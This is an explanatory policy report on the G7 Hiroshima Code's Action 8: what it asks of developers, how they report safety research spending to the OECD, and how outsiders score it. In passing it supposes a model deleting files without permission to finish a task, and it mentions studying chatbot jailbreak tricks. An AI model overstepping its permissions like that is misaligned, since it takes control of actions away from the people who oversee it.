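# Action 8 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: research on AI safety, security and societal risks

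## What Action 8 asks of developers

Action 8 is one of eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code), published on 30 October 2023. It calls on organizations that build the most advanced AI systems to prioritize research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and to invest in measures that reduce those risks. The Code is voluntary and does not specify an amount of spending. Anyone reporting on Action 8 or judging whether a company has followed it therefore has to rely on its wording.

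The G7 is a group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, its leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The summit communiqué, excerpted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), set a deadline of the end of the year. On 7 September, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten draft principles. On 30 October, the leaders issued eleven principles, briefly in the Guiding Principles and as fuller instructions for developers in the Code.

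In the preamble, the G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" and asks organizations to follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", meaning that the more harm a system could do, the more its developer should do about it. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse the Code. The G7 offered it for use while governments work out more lasting rules, and in a statement issued the same day as the Code, the leaders of the G7 (2023) promised to review and update it as necessary. The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organization, runs to March 2026 and lists no revision of the Code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal survey from October, still classes it as voluntary.

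Developers have endorsed the Code in general terms. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in November 2023 that it supports the Code, which "will inform our development and deployment practices" (quoted in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024). The G7 leaders had asked developers to apply the Code, which is a stronger commitment than letting it inform their practices.

The Code is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) treats it as "soft law", which courts cannot enforce directly but which private contracts can refer to and which can influence decisions about civil liability. Companies may also follow the Code because they expect binding rules later. The Code is more effective in all these ways when it is clear what conduct it requires, and Action 8 is clearer in some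 parts than in others.

### The four duties

Under the headline of Action 8, developers should "prioritize" both research into reducing societal, safety and security risks and spending on mitigation measures that work. The three short paragraphs that follow contain four separate duties.

The first commitment is to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" that advances AI safety, security and trustworthiness and addresses "key risks", a phrase the G7 leaves undefined. The three verbs cover research by a developer's own staff, research with others, and funding. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, for example, cites shared safety research and outside testing that the company has supported through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and through work with American and British government institutes. This counts as collaboration under Action 8. Since "and"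 joins the verbs, a developer that keeps all its research in-house has done only part of what it committed to.

The second duty is to invest in developing "appropriate mitigation tools". The third is to "work to proactively manage the risks of advanced AI systems", including their environmental and climate impacts. The grammar is ambiguous, so "work to" can be read as part of the commitment or as a separate, softer promise. Either way, the developer promises only effort, so rising emissions would not by themselves break the promise.

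In the ministers' September draft, the G7 put "societal, environmental and safety risks" in the headline. By October it had added "security" to the headline and moved the environment to the body, where it appears among the risks to manage but not in the list of research subjects. A developer can fairly report research on its data centres' electricity use under Action 8, but the text does not specifically mention it.

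The fourth duty, to share research and best practices on reducing risk, is worded more weakly than the others. Organizations "commit" to research and to tools, but they "are encouraged" to share. A developer that endorses the Code and then does no safety research has therefore broken a commitment, while one that does the research but publishes none of it has only declined an encouragement. Action 4 is firmer about information on safety and security risks, which developers "should" share with one another and with public authorities, as appropriate.

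Principle 8 of the companion document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has the same headline but only one explanatory sentence. The Code adds the word "commit", the research subjects, the environmental clause and the encouragement to share. Quoting principle 8 in place of Action 8 therefore understates the commitment.

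### Research and mitigation measures

The headline distinguishes research from mitigation measures, though the two are easily confused. Research produces knowledge about a risk or about ways to reduce it. A mitigation measure is a tool or practice that lowers the risk in a system people use. For example, a team that studies how users trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, and works out why the tricks succeed, is doing research. If engineers then build a filter that catches such requests and run it on every conversation, the filter is a mitigation measure.

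A filter that serves millions of users needs computing power and staff every day, costs more as the business grows, and protects one company's product. A published study may cost far less and help every developer. If a company reports its spending on both as one large figure for "safety", readers cannot tell whether it has learned anything new.

Some work could fall under both Action 8 and another action, and the G7 gives no rule for sorting such cases. Action 1 calls for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A routine round before a release is testing, but testers who devise a new method of attack and explain why it works are also doing research. Similarly, Action 6 asks developers to invest in protecting their models from theft, and the same expense would also count as a measure against security risks under Action 8.

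Action 8 also gives no criteria for telling a good measure from a poor one. Its headline calls for "effective" measures, and its body calls for "appropriate" tools. A filter that stops a tenth of dangerous requests is a mitigation tool, but somebody would have to decide whether it is effective. Action 8 does not require developers to measure this.

### A wide field of research

The Code names these subjects for research:

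- upholding democratic values
- respect for human rights
- the protection of children and vulnerable groups
- intellectual property rights
- privacy
- harmful bias
- misinformation, disinformation and the manipulation of information

The words "such as" introduce the list, so its items are examples. A developer need not cover all of them and may work on other subjects.

People who work on AI safety often use "safety research" in a much narrower sense, to mean technical work on the models themselves. This includes making models reliably follow their developers' intentions, usually called alignment, and understanding the computations that lead to a model's answers, called interpretability. For example, a technical safety team might tell a model never to delete files without permission, then check whether it obeys when deleting them would finish the job sooner. A team studying societal risks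 might give a hiring tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, and count how often the name changes the result.

Both studies belong under Action 8. The hiring study addresses harmful bias, which is on the action's list of subjects. The file-deletion study falls under the general term "AI safety", since the list includes neither alignment nor interpretability. Habuka and Socol de la Osa sort the eleven actions into three groups. They put Action 8 under ethical and societal considerations, apart from risk management, and label it "research prioritization for societal safety". That is a fair description of the examples, but it understates the scope of the headline, which covers safety and security as well as societal risks.

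Action 8 is so broad that two developers can both report that they prioritize research under it while having no research subject in common. One might fund only work on copyright and child protection, and the other only work on the inner workings of models. Both would be consistent with the text, but comparing their totals would mean very little.

### Research clauses in Actions 1 and 7

The Code does name technical research, but under other actions. Action 1, which covers finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, mostly by testing, closes with a paragraph on research that includes interpretability and robustness against misuse. Action 7, on ways to show that AI produced a piece of content, also has a research clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) similarly place interpretability under testing and societal research in a separate item.

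| Place in the Code | Strength of the wording | Subjects of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1, last paragraph | "should also endeavor to advance" | Interpretability and explainability, transparency, fairness, bias and disinformation, safety and security, robustness against misuse |
| Action 7 | "should collaborate and invest in research, as appropriate" | Content authentication and provenance, such as watermarks |
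| Action 8 | "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in" | AI safety, security and trustworthiness in general, with mostly societal examples |

Interpretability, which many safety researchers consider central, is oddly named only in the clause that uses "endeavor", the weakest of the three verbs. Action 8 uses "commit", but it covers interpretability only if "AI safety" is read to include it. A developer that wanted to do as little technical research as possible could cite "endeavor" to justify doing little interpretability work, and Action 8's examples to justify choosing other research.

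Because the actions overlap, the same research can also be counted twice. Research on watermarks belongs to Action 7 because it helps people recognize AI-generated images, but it may also reduce disinformation, a subject under Action 8. OpenAI describes years of research and product development on the provenance of AI-generated media, which it could reasonably report under either action or both. To see all of a developer's research effort, a reader would need to look at its answers on all three actions and count each project once.

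### What the text leaves open

Action 8 does not specify how much developers should spend on this research, either as a sum or as a percentage. The proposal that they devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety comes from researchers outside the G7, and spending less does not breach the Code.

Action 8 also sets no baseline, meaning a starting point or a total against which to measure the spending. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety research in one year and $20 million in the next, while its whole research budget grows from $100 million to $400 million. Its spending on safety research has doubled, but the share of its research budget that goes to safety has fallen from 10% to 5%. The text does not specify which of these figures determines whether the developer is prioritizing safety research.

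The commitment therefore depends on the word "prioritize", which is not defined. It could mean that safety research comes before other spending, that it grows faster, or merely that it gets serious attention. The first and strongest reading is hard to sustain because Action 9, on AI systems for the climate crisis, global health and education, also begins with "prioritize", and the G7 does not rank the two actions.

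The only instruction about scale is in the preamble, where the G7 asks organizations to follow the actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks". If a developer's systems become much more dangerous from one year to the next and its safety research stays the same, a critic can argue that the developer isn't following the preamble. But that argument needs a measure of risk, which the developer normally supplies.

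Action 8 sets no deadline and no penalty for noncompliance. In the preamble, the G7 promised monitoring tools to help organizations stay accountable. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, has since built a public questionnaire called the reporting framework. Participation is also voluntary. One of the framework's seven themes is "Research and investment" (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, *Inside AI risk management*, 2026).

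There is a reasonable case for leaving so much open. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) presents the abstract wording as deliberate, because it let parties with different perspectives agree on one text. The G7's members also regulate AI in very different ways. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have preferred lighter or sector-specific rules, and a fixed spending duty would have forced them to confront that disagreement. The organizations differ even more than the legal systems. Those that published the first answers to the questionnaire in April 2025 included Google, OpenAI and, according to CAIDP's list, Fayston Preparatory School, and no single percentage could make sense for all of them. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, credit the reporting framework's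 flexibility with making such diverse participation possible.

The objection is that almost any research satisfies the text. A large developer that paid for one modest privacy study a year could claim to conduct and invest in research on a subject that Action 8 names, and nothing in the text would contradict it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are sympathetic to the Code, write that "its lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They would like fuller guidance on how organizations should foster research that protects fairness, privacy and intellectual property, perhaps by reference to existing international standards. CAIDP wants the G7 to make the voluntary principles legally enforceable, but none of its four recommendations to the 2025 leaders' summit concerned research spending.

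The case for openness explains why the Code sets no common target for spending on safety research. It does much less to explain why Action 8 does not include a duty for each organization to state what it spent on that research and out of what total. A school and a frontier developer could both report these figures, even though they cannot share a target. Such a duty would suit an organization of any size under any of the G7's legal systems.

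## How developers report their research and investment

The OECD does not ask for these figures in version 1 of its reporting framework, which it launched in February 2025. Each organization answers the questionnaire in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers as that organization's filing. Developers account for Action 8 in these filings, whose value depends on what the OECD asks and checks.

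### From submission to publication

The OECD accepts filings only from organizations in its member countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), and in other countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, point out that this excludes companies in Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although their governments support HAIP. The technical threshold is low, because the OECD defines an advanced AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, a definition that would include a spam filter.

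Version 1 has 39 questions in seven sections, most of them open-ended. The OECD estimates in its instructions to filers, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that the form takes three to four hours, or about five minutes a question. The organization must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. It must file again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for more submissions in between.

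The OECD secretariat checks that the organization is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. It does not assess the substance of the answers. It may request supporting information, which it keeps private, but it does not promise to check the filing against that information. It then publishes the filing in full.

An organization that commits to the Code and files a report can appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list with the names and logos of participants. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It may remove an organization for any of four reasons:

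- the organization turns out not to be in an eligible country
- it has not filed for more than a year
- it does not answer a request for an additional submission in time
- it acted out of line with its filing, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge

Only the last of these concerns the content of a filing. Since the secretariat does not verify content, the evidence would probably have to come from outside, such as from a journalist or a former employee. The rule also gives companies a reason to answer vaguely. If a company spent $20 million on safety research but reported $50 million, the figure could be shown to be false, but a claim to have invested "heavily" would be very hard to contradict.

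### The questions on research

Section 6 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covers research and investment. The section has four questions, and its heading refers to Actions 1, 7 and 8. A fifth relevant question, 4g, is in the section on governance and incidents.

| Question | What the OECD asks about | Closest passage in the Code |
|---|---|---|
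| 6a | How the organization advances research and investment in security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, interpretability, transparency, robustness and trustworthiness | Action 1, last paragraph |
| 6b | How it collaborates on and invests in research on content authentication and provenance | Action 7 |
| 6c | Whether it takes part in research projects, collaborations and investments that advance AI safety, security and trustworthiness, and in tools for evaluating and reducing risk | Action 8, on research and mitigation tools |
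| 6d | What research or investment it is pursuing to minimize socio-economic or environmental risks | Action 8, on managing risks |
| 4g | How it shares research and best practices on managing risk | Action 8, on sharing |

The OECD took almost all the subjects in 6a from Action 1. Of the subjects Action 8 lists, it included only bias and disinformation. It asks elsewhere how organizations protect privacy and intellectual property, but those questions are about current practices, not research. A developer with a large research programme on child safety would find no question in Section 6 that mentions the subject.

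Question 6c is closer to Action 8, but it begins "Does your organization participate", so a developer could answer it with just "yes". Question 4g is easy to overlook because its section heading lists five actions but not Action 8. Anyone collecting a developer's answers on Action 8 needs to read both sections.

None of these five questions contains the word "prioritize", on which the commitment depends. The OECD uses it only in Section 7, where it asks whether organizations prioritize AI projects that support the UN's development goals. The OECD also doesn't ask how much an organization spends on safety research, what share of its budget that is, or whether the amount has risen. Filers may volunteer these figures, but the OECD tells them to leave out confidential and proprietary data, which gives a company that treats its research budget as secret a good reason to omit it.

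### Three filings from April 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed on 15 April 2025 but used the form very differently. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long. The company answered all four questions in Section 6 by naming parts of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website, without describing any research project. For 6a it named five parts, including "Risk Identification" and "Public Benefit Research and Support", and for 6c it named one, on risk assessment and mitigation.

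The filing has not changed, but the pointers in its answer to 6a now lead to a newer text than the one Anthropic had in view. The version of 23 July 2026 lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research among the dangers for which Anthropic has set thresholds. An earlier version names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI research, but not misaligned systems. Anthropic keeps archived copies of the hub for each half-year since January 2025, so readers can recover the older text.

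In the July 2026 hub, Anthropic reports a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, an initial $150 million for a fellowship programme that places people in nonprofits, and $200 million for a fund to study AI's economic effects and policies to deal with them. These total $550 million, but only the economic fund, which fits Action 8's broad idea of societal risk, clearly pays for research into a risk from AI. Anthropic does not state over how many years it will spend the fund's money. It also says it publishes research on alignment, interpretability and discriminatory outputs, but does not say how much it spends on any of it.

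OpenAI's 30-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes, in its answer to question 6a, internal research in four areas: robustness and red-teaming, transparency and interpretability, bias and fairness, and the prevention of misuse. It links to published work, such as a study that used language models to explain the behaviour of individual neurons in another model. It also mentions grants, fellowships and academic partnerships, but does not name the recipients or state how much they received. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" but gives no total.

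Even a total would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI's filing does not separate research from mitigation under misuse prevention. That category includes both studying how people might abuse the company's models and disrupting the accounts of those who do.

The weakest answer is to 6c, the question closest to Action 8. OpenAI refers the reader to its answer to 5b, which is about labelling AI-generated content. That answer describes watermarks for synthetic speech, work on an industry standard for tracing the origin of images, and a $2 million fund for AI education set up with Microsoft. OpenAI gives the same reference for 6b, where it fits, so someone may have copied it into the wrong box. OpenAI had better material in other sections, including its work with the American and British AI safety institutes. The misplaced reference still met the OECD's requirements because the box contained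 an answer.

OpenAI responds most fully to the text of Action 8 under 4g, where it discusses children and vulnerable groups, democratic values and human rights, and harmful bias, all of which are on the action's list, and cites work on each. Someone who read only Section 6 would miss this and underrate the company's research on societal risks.

Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, also filed in April 2025. Its nine-page filing is the shortest of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues list. It outlines how the firm advises clients, since its business is to support other organizations' AI work. A firm like this may have very little investment in safety research to report, and that need not count against it. A filing's length is also a poor guide to how much it reports. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed 43 pages but marked several sections "not applicable"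 because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

### What reviewers made of the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed 20 filings for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists growing investment in AI safety as one of ten findings. It reports that organizations put resources into areas such as cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness, often through their own research, open-source work and partnerships.

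The filings can support the second statement much better than the first. Showing growth requires data from two dates, but all 20 filings came from the first round, and the questionnaire had no questions about earlier years. The summary also gives no figure for growth. Spending on safety research may well have risen, but this finding does not measure any increase.

Bogen and colleagues drew on a wider range of evidence: 24 filings, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed the framework, worked in civil society or built and deployed AI. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the whole field. Their findings about the filings do not depend on the survey. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted filings, donate to Brookings.

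Bogen and colleagues found the filings hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. About a third relied heavily on links to outside pages, and a similar proportion, including OpenAI, referred back to their own earlier answers. Large companies with many public documents tended to link more, while smaller ones more often wrote their explanations on the form. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the companies under the most public scrutiny may end up giving less detail, even though they could give the most.

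Most filers also failed to distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. This matters for Action 8 because a general description does not show whether a grant programme has been promised or completed. Filers gave few numbers, and their descriptions of red-teaming and safety evaluations rarely included error rates or benchmark results. The study recommends adding quantitative measurements in general and clearer guidance on what a good answer looks like, but it does not call for companies to publish their research budgets. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since produced similar guidance for Japanese filers, explaining the purpose of each question and the elements of an answer.

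Flexible questions have defenders, including many of the organizations that filed reports. Participants told the OECD that ranking the reports could penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part. A company that admitted to a small research budget would look worse than a rival that described a similar budget favorably. The OECD's *Building trust in AI* adds a technical reason, based on Anthropic's experience of revising its safety policy. Methods for evaluating models can quickly go out of date, so a fixed list of questions about them would too.

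The worry about rankings also applies to spending figures, at least while disclosure is optional and each company chooses its own definition of safety research. The technical argument is weaker for spending, because last year's figure remains usable, whereas a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may be obsolete in a year. The boundaries of safety research do shift, but a company can address this by stating which work it counted.

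### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting form on 28 May in Paris, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The new form distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, and lets filers refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. The main aim was to widen participation. According to IT-Online, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the streamlined process would help small and medium-sized firms in particular.

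The OECD's introduction to the new version, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes structured questions built around the Code's 11 actions. If the form follows that description closely, Action 8 should have its own answers, separate from those on Actions 1 and 7, which would remove some of the confusion in the old Section 6. But neither the introduction nor the launch notice quotes the questions, so they do not show how the questions on Action 8 are worded or whether the OECD now asks about spending.

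The split by role weakens one objection to asking about research budgets. In version 1 everyone had to answer the same questions, and a question about research budgets makes little sense for a consultancy with a nine-page filing. The OECD can now ask only model developers.

By late November 2026, the OECD's public list showed 35 filings dated that year, 31 of them published on 2 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all filed again. The most useful points to compare with 2025 are whether Anthropic describes its research on the form or still points to its hub, whether OpenAI's answer on research collaboration now addresses that subject, and whether each of the three companies gives the amount it invests. The OECD plans another analytical review, which will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

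Amazon and SoftBank had both passed the 12-month limit for filing again, which is a ground for delisting. According to the OECD, they were among more than 50 organizations that had pledged in May to use the new version, but the November list shows nothing from Amazon after October 2025 or from SoftBank after April 2025. The OECD's rules state that organizations "must" file annually, but in its launch notice the OECD only invites them to.

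### What an informative answer would contain

A useful answer on Action 8 would state the amount invested, what it includes, the period it covers, and how it changed from the previous year. It would also distinguish completed work from planned work. A developer could fit all of this in one paragraph on either version of the form.

Suppose a company reports that it spent $40 million on safety research in the calendar year 2026, with $30 million going to its own teams and their computing and $10 million to grants for outside researchers. It says the figure covers studies of alignment, interpretability, misuse and bias. The figure excludes the cost of running filters and routine tests before a release. It also excludes research on watermarks, which the company reports under Action 7. Readers can then tell research from mitigation measures and will not count the watermark research twice.

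The company adds that it spent $25 million in 2025, using the same definition. If it had since widened the definition, for instance to include red-teaming, it would need to recalculate the 2025 figure, because otherwise the change in definition would look like growth in spending. Stating its total spending on AI research and development for both years would also help readers work out what share falls under the definition.

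Finally, the company lists the studies it published and the grants it paid during the year. It reports separately that it has promised a further $15 million for 2027, and does not count that sum in the $40 million. In next year's filing, it reports how much of the $15 million it spent. A company that considers exact figures too sensitive could round them to the nearest $10 million. A consultancy that does no research could enter zero and add a sentence about its role.

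## How to check whether a developer keeps the commitment

When a filing gives no spending figures, an outsider has to look for evidence elsewhere. The four usable measures are money, computing power, staff and publications. Each is more informative as a share than as an amount, because "prioritize" implies a comparison. The most direct comparison is the safety share, which is spending on safety research divided by a stated total, such as all spending on AI research and development.

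### Four measures

Spending figures measure pay, computing and grants in a single unit. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, so a securities filing, such as the one Anthropic made in 2026, is the first place to look for a total. The rules do not require companies to list safety research separately. Developers announce some amounts, such as Anthropic's $200 million economic research fund, but that sum leaves out the work of the company's own safety teams. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers twice a year.

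Computing power matters because much research on large models is impossible without it, however many people a company hires. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* puts total computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic. One percent of OpenAI's capacity would be 19 megawatts. These totals can only serve as the denominator when calculating the share used for safety research, since they do not separate that research from other work. A computing share also understates research that needs few chips. A study of how teenagers use chatbots may consist mostly of interviews, but it belongs under Action 8 as much as an experiment on a large model does.

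A headcount shows whether a developer employs anyone to do safety research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024. That number is too old to describe OpenAI today. For 2026, the Future of Life Institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It mentions dedicated teams at the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but this mention does not show how large they are. Counting by job title can also mislead, because an engineer who spends one day a week on safety may count as a whole person or as nobody.

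Publications are the easiest evidence to inspect because anyone can read and judge them. The Future of Life Institute uses a list of safety papers from AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, and adds newer work. A simple count gives a short test report the same weight as a two-year study. It also misses unpublished research, which Action 8 only encourages developers to share. A team short of resources can still publish. The Superalignment team released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

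### One developer, several safety shares

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development. It spends $7.5 billion on computing, $1.75 billion on 2,500 researchers at $700,000 each, and the remaining $750 million on data and equipment. The 200 researchers who work on safety cost $140 million and use $150 million worth of computing, a total of $290 million.

The safety share is therefore 2.9%. Safety research gets 8% of the researchers and 2% of the computing. A company that wanted to look good could publish only the headcount figure, which would be accurate.

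The range becomes much wider once the developer can choose what to count as safety and what to divide by.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and their computing | $290 million | $10 billion of research and development | 2.9% |
| Safety research, plus $900 million for testing, filters and security | $1.19 billion | $10 billion of research and development | 11.9% |
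| Safety research, testing, filters and security, plus $2 billion for training models to behave reliably and harmlessly | $3.19 billion | $10 billion of research and development | 31.9% |
| Safety researchers and their computing | $290 million | $20 billion of total costs | 1.45% |

The highest share is 22 times the lowest, although the developer has done the same work in every row. For the research duty in Action 8, 2.9% is the best of the four figures. The 11.9% figure includes mitigation measures, and it may also be miscalculated. Running filters for customers is normally an operating cost, so some of the $900 million may not be part of the $10 billion. If none of it is, the developer would have to add it to the $10 billion too, and the share would be 10.9%.

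The $2 billion for training is the hardest item to classify. Training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests often also teaches it to follow ordinary instructions, which customers pay for, so the developer would do much of this work for commercial reasons alone. Counting all of it as safety spending brings the developer close to the one-third share that some researchers want, even if it does no additional safety studies.

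An outsider will rarely have all these numbers, but can still estimate a range. Suppose a journalist knows the developer's total spending, its computing bill, and the number and cost of its safety researchers, but can only guess that those researchers use between 1% and 4% of the computing. Their computing would cost between $75 million and $300 million. Adding $140 million for staff gives a safety share between 2.2% and 4.4%. Even with such a wide range, the journalist could reject a claim that the developer spends a tenth of its research budget on safety research.

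### Scores for the White House commitments

Some researchers score companies on what they disclose instead of estimating their spending. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the 16 companies that had accepted the White House's 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. One of the eight commitments, to "prioritize research on societal risks", is worded much like Action 8.

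The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Small gaps near the top don't mean much, because the paper is inconsistent about some totals. Anthropic and Microsoft also score 83% in the text, but 80% and 73% in the table of individual indicators.

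Wang and colleagues scored companies on the societal risks commitment using four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Companies averaged 55%. Google earned all four points and OpenAI earned three. Apple, which ranked last across all the commitments, tied with Anthropic at 50% on this one.

Anthropic and Apple both scored 50%, which shows how little the score depends on the amount of research. Anthropic could have doubled its safety research, or cut most of it, and received the same score. It earned its research point for work that included interpretability and the supervision of AI systems. Apple earned the same point for publishing papers on AI safety, and the example cited is a study on reducing toxic output. Apple's other point was for privacy, and Anthropic's was for reporting child sexual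 abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such reports.

The researchers also defined safety research differently from Action 8. They gave Adobe no research point because they did not regard its work on fairness as AI safety research. They gave Amazon one for developing and sharing tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. Under Action 8, Adobe's work would count as research because harmful bias is on the action's list of subjects, and Amazon's tools would be closer to mitigation measures.

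None of the four indicators tests whether a company prioritizes research. The indicator on trust and safety teams comes closest because it required evidence that the company gave its team adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection met it. On research, a company that spent $5 million on safety and $5 billion on making its models more capable would earn the same point as one that split its money equally. Priority depends on what a company gives up for safety research when safety and capability work compete for the same people and chips, and a list of disclosed activities does not show this.

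Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They set a minimum standard because the White House's wording was so vague, and they question whether such broad commitments are meaningful. The companies also had not promised to publish most of this information, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. It praises Anthropic for a web page that lists what the company has done on each of its voluntary commitments, including those in the G7 Code. An outsider checking Action 8 could start with that page.

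### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies on expert judgment. For its summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included news reports and the companies' own documents. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

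The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey in April. Five of the nine answered, and the institute published their answers in full. One part covers safety practices, frameworks and teams, so the answers may help readers estimate how many people work on safety.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
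| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text but a C in its table. The C fits better because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that a C+ represents.

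Safety research comes under existential safety, the domain on extreme risks from future systems. Of its four indicators, one covers published technical work on extreme risks and another covers support for outside researchers, such as funding, mentoring and access to models. The other two cover the company's strategy and its monitoring of models used internally. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted the four indicators equally, research would make up half of this domain and one-twelfth of the overall grade. An overall C+ is therefore weak evidence about whether a company carries out Action 8.

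The domain grade isn't much better for this purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the others only because they had stronger records in research and in supporting outside researchers. A company with a substantial research programme can therefore still get a D+. The research indicator also covers only extreme risks, so a developer could run a large programme on bias or child protection without improving its grade. Publishing a HAIP filing helps a developer's grade in a different domain, information sharing.

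Readers can reasonably object to an advocacy group awarding these grades. The institute chooses the indicators, gathers the evidence and selects the panel. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organized, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could do excellent safety research and still reject that policy. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer pulled down an average.

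In its defence, the institute leaves the grading to outside experts, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The two contested indicators are only a small part of the index. The institute also publishes the evidence behind the grades, so a sceptical reader can ignore the grades and examine the material on research. A larger problem for any grader is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

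### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A numerical promise should be easier to check than a promise to prioritize research. In July 2023, three months before the G7 published the Code, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the new Superalignment team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, likewise described the pledge as 20% of the compute "secured so far".

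The words "to date" make the pledge much smaller than it first appears, because they limit it to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge would cover 20, an average of 5 a year for four years. If OpenAI used 200 units in the final year, 5 units would be only 2.5% of that year's computing.

The timing was also unclear. One person familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the computing in the fourth.

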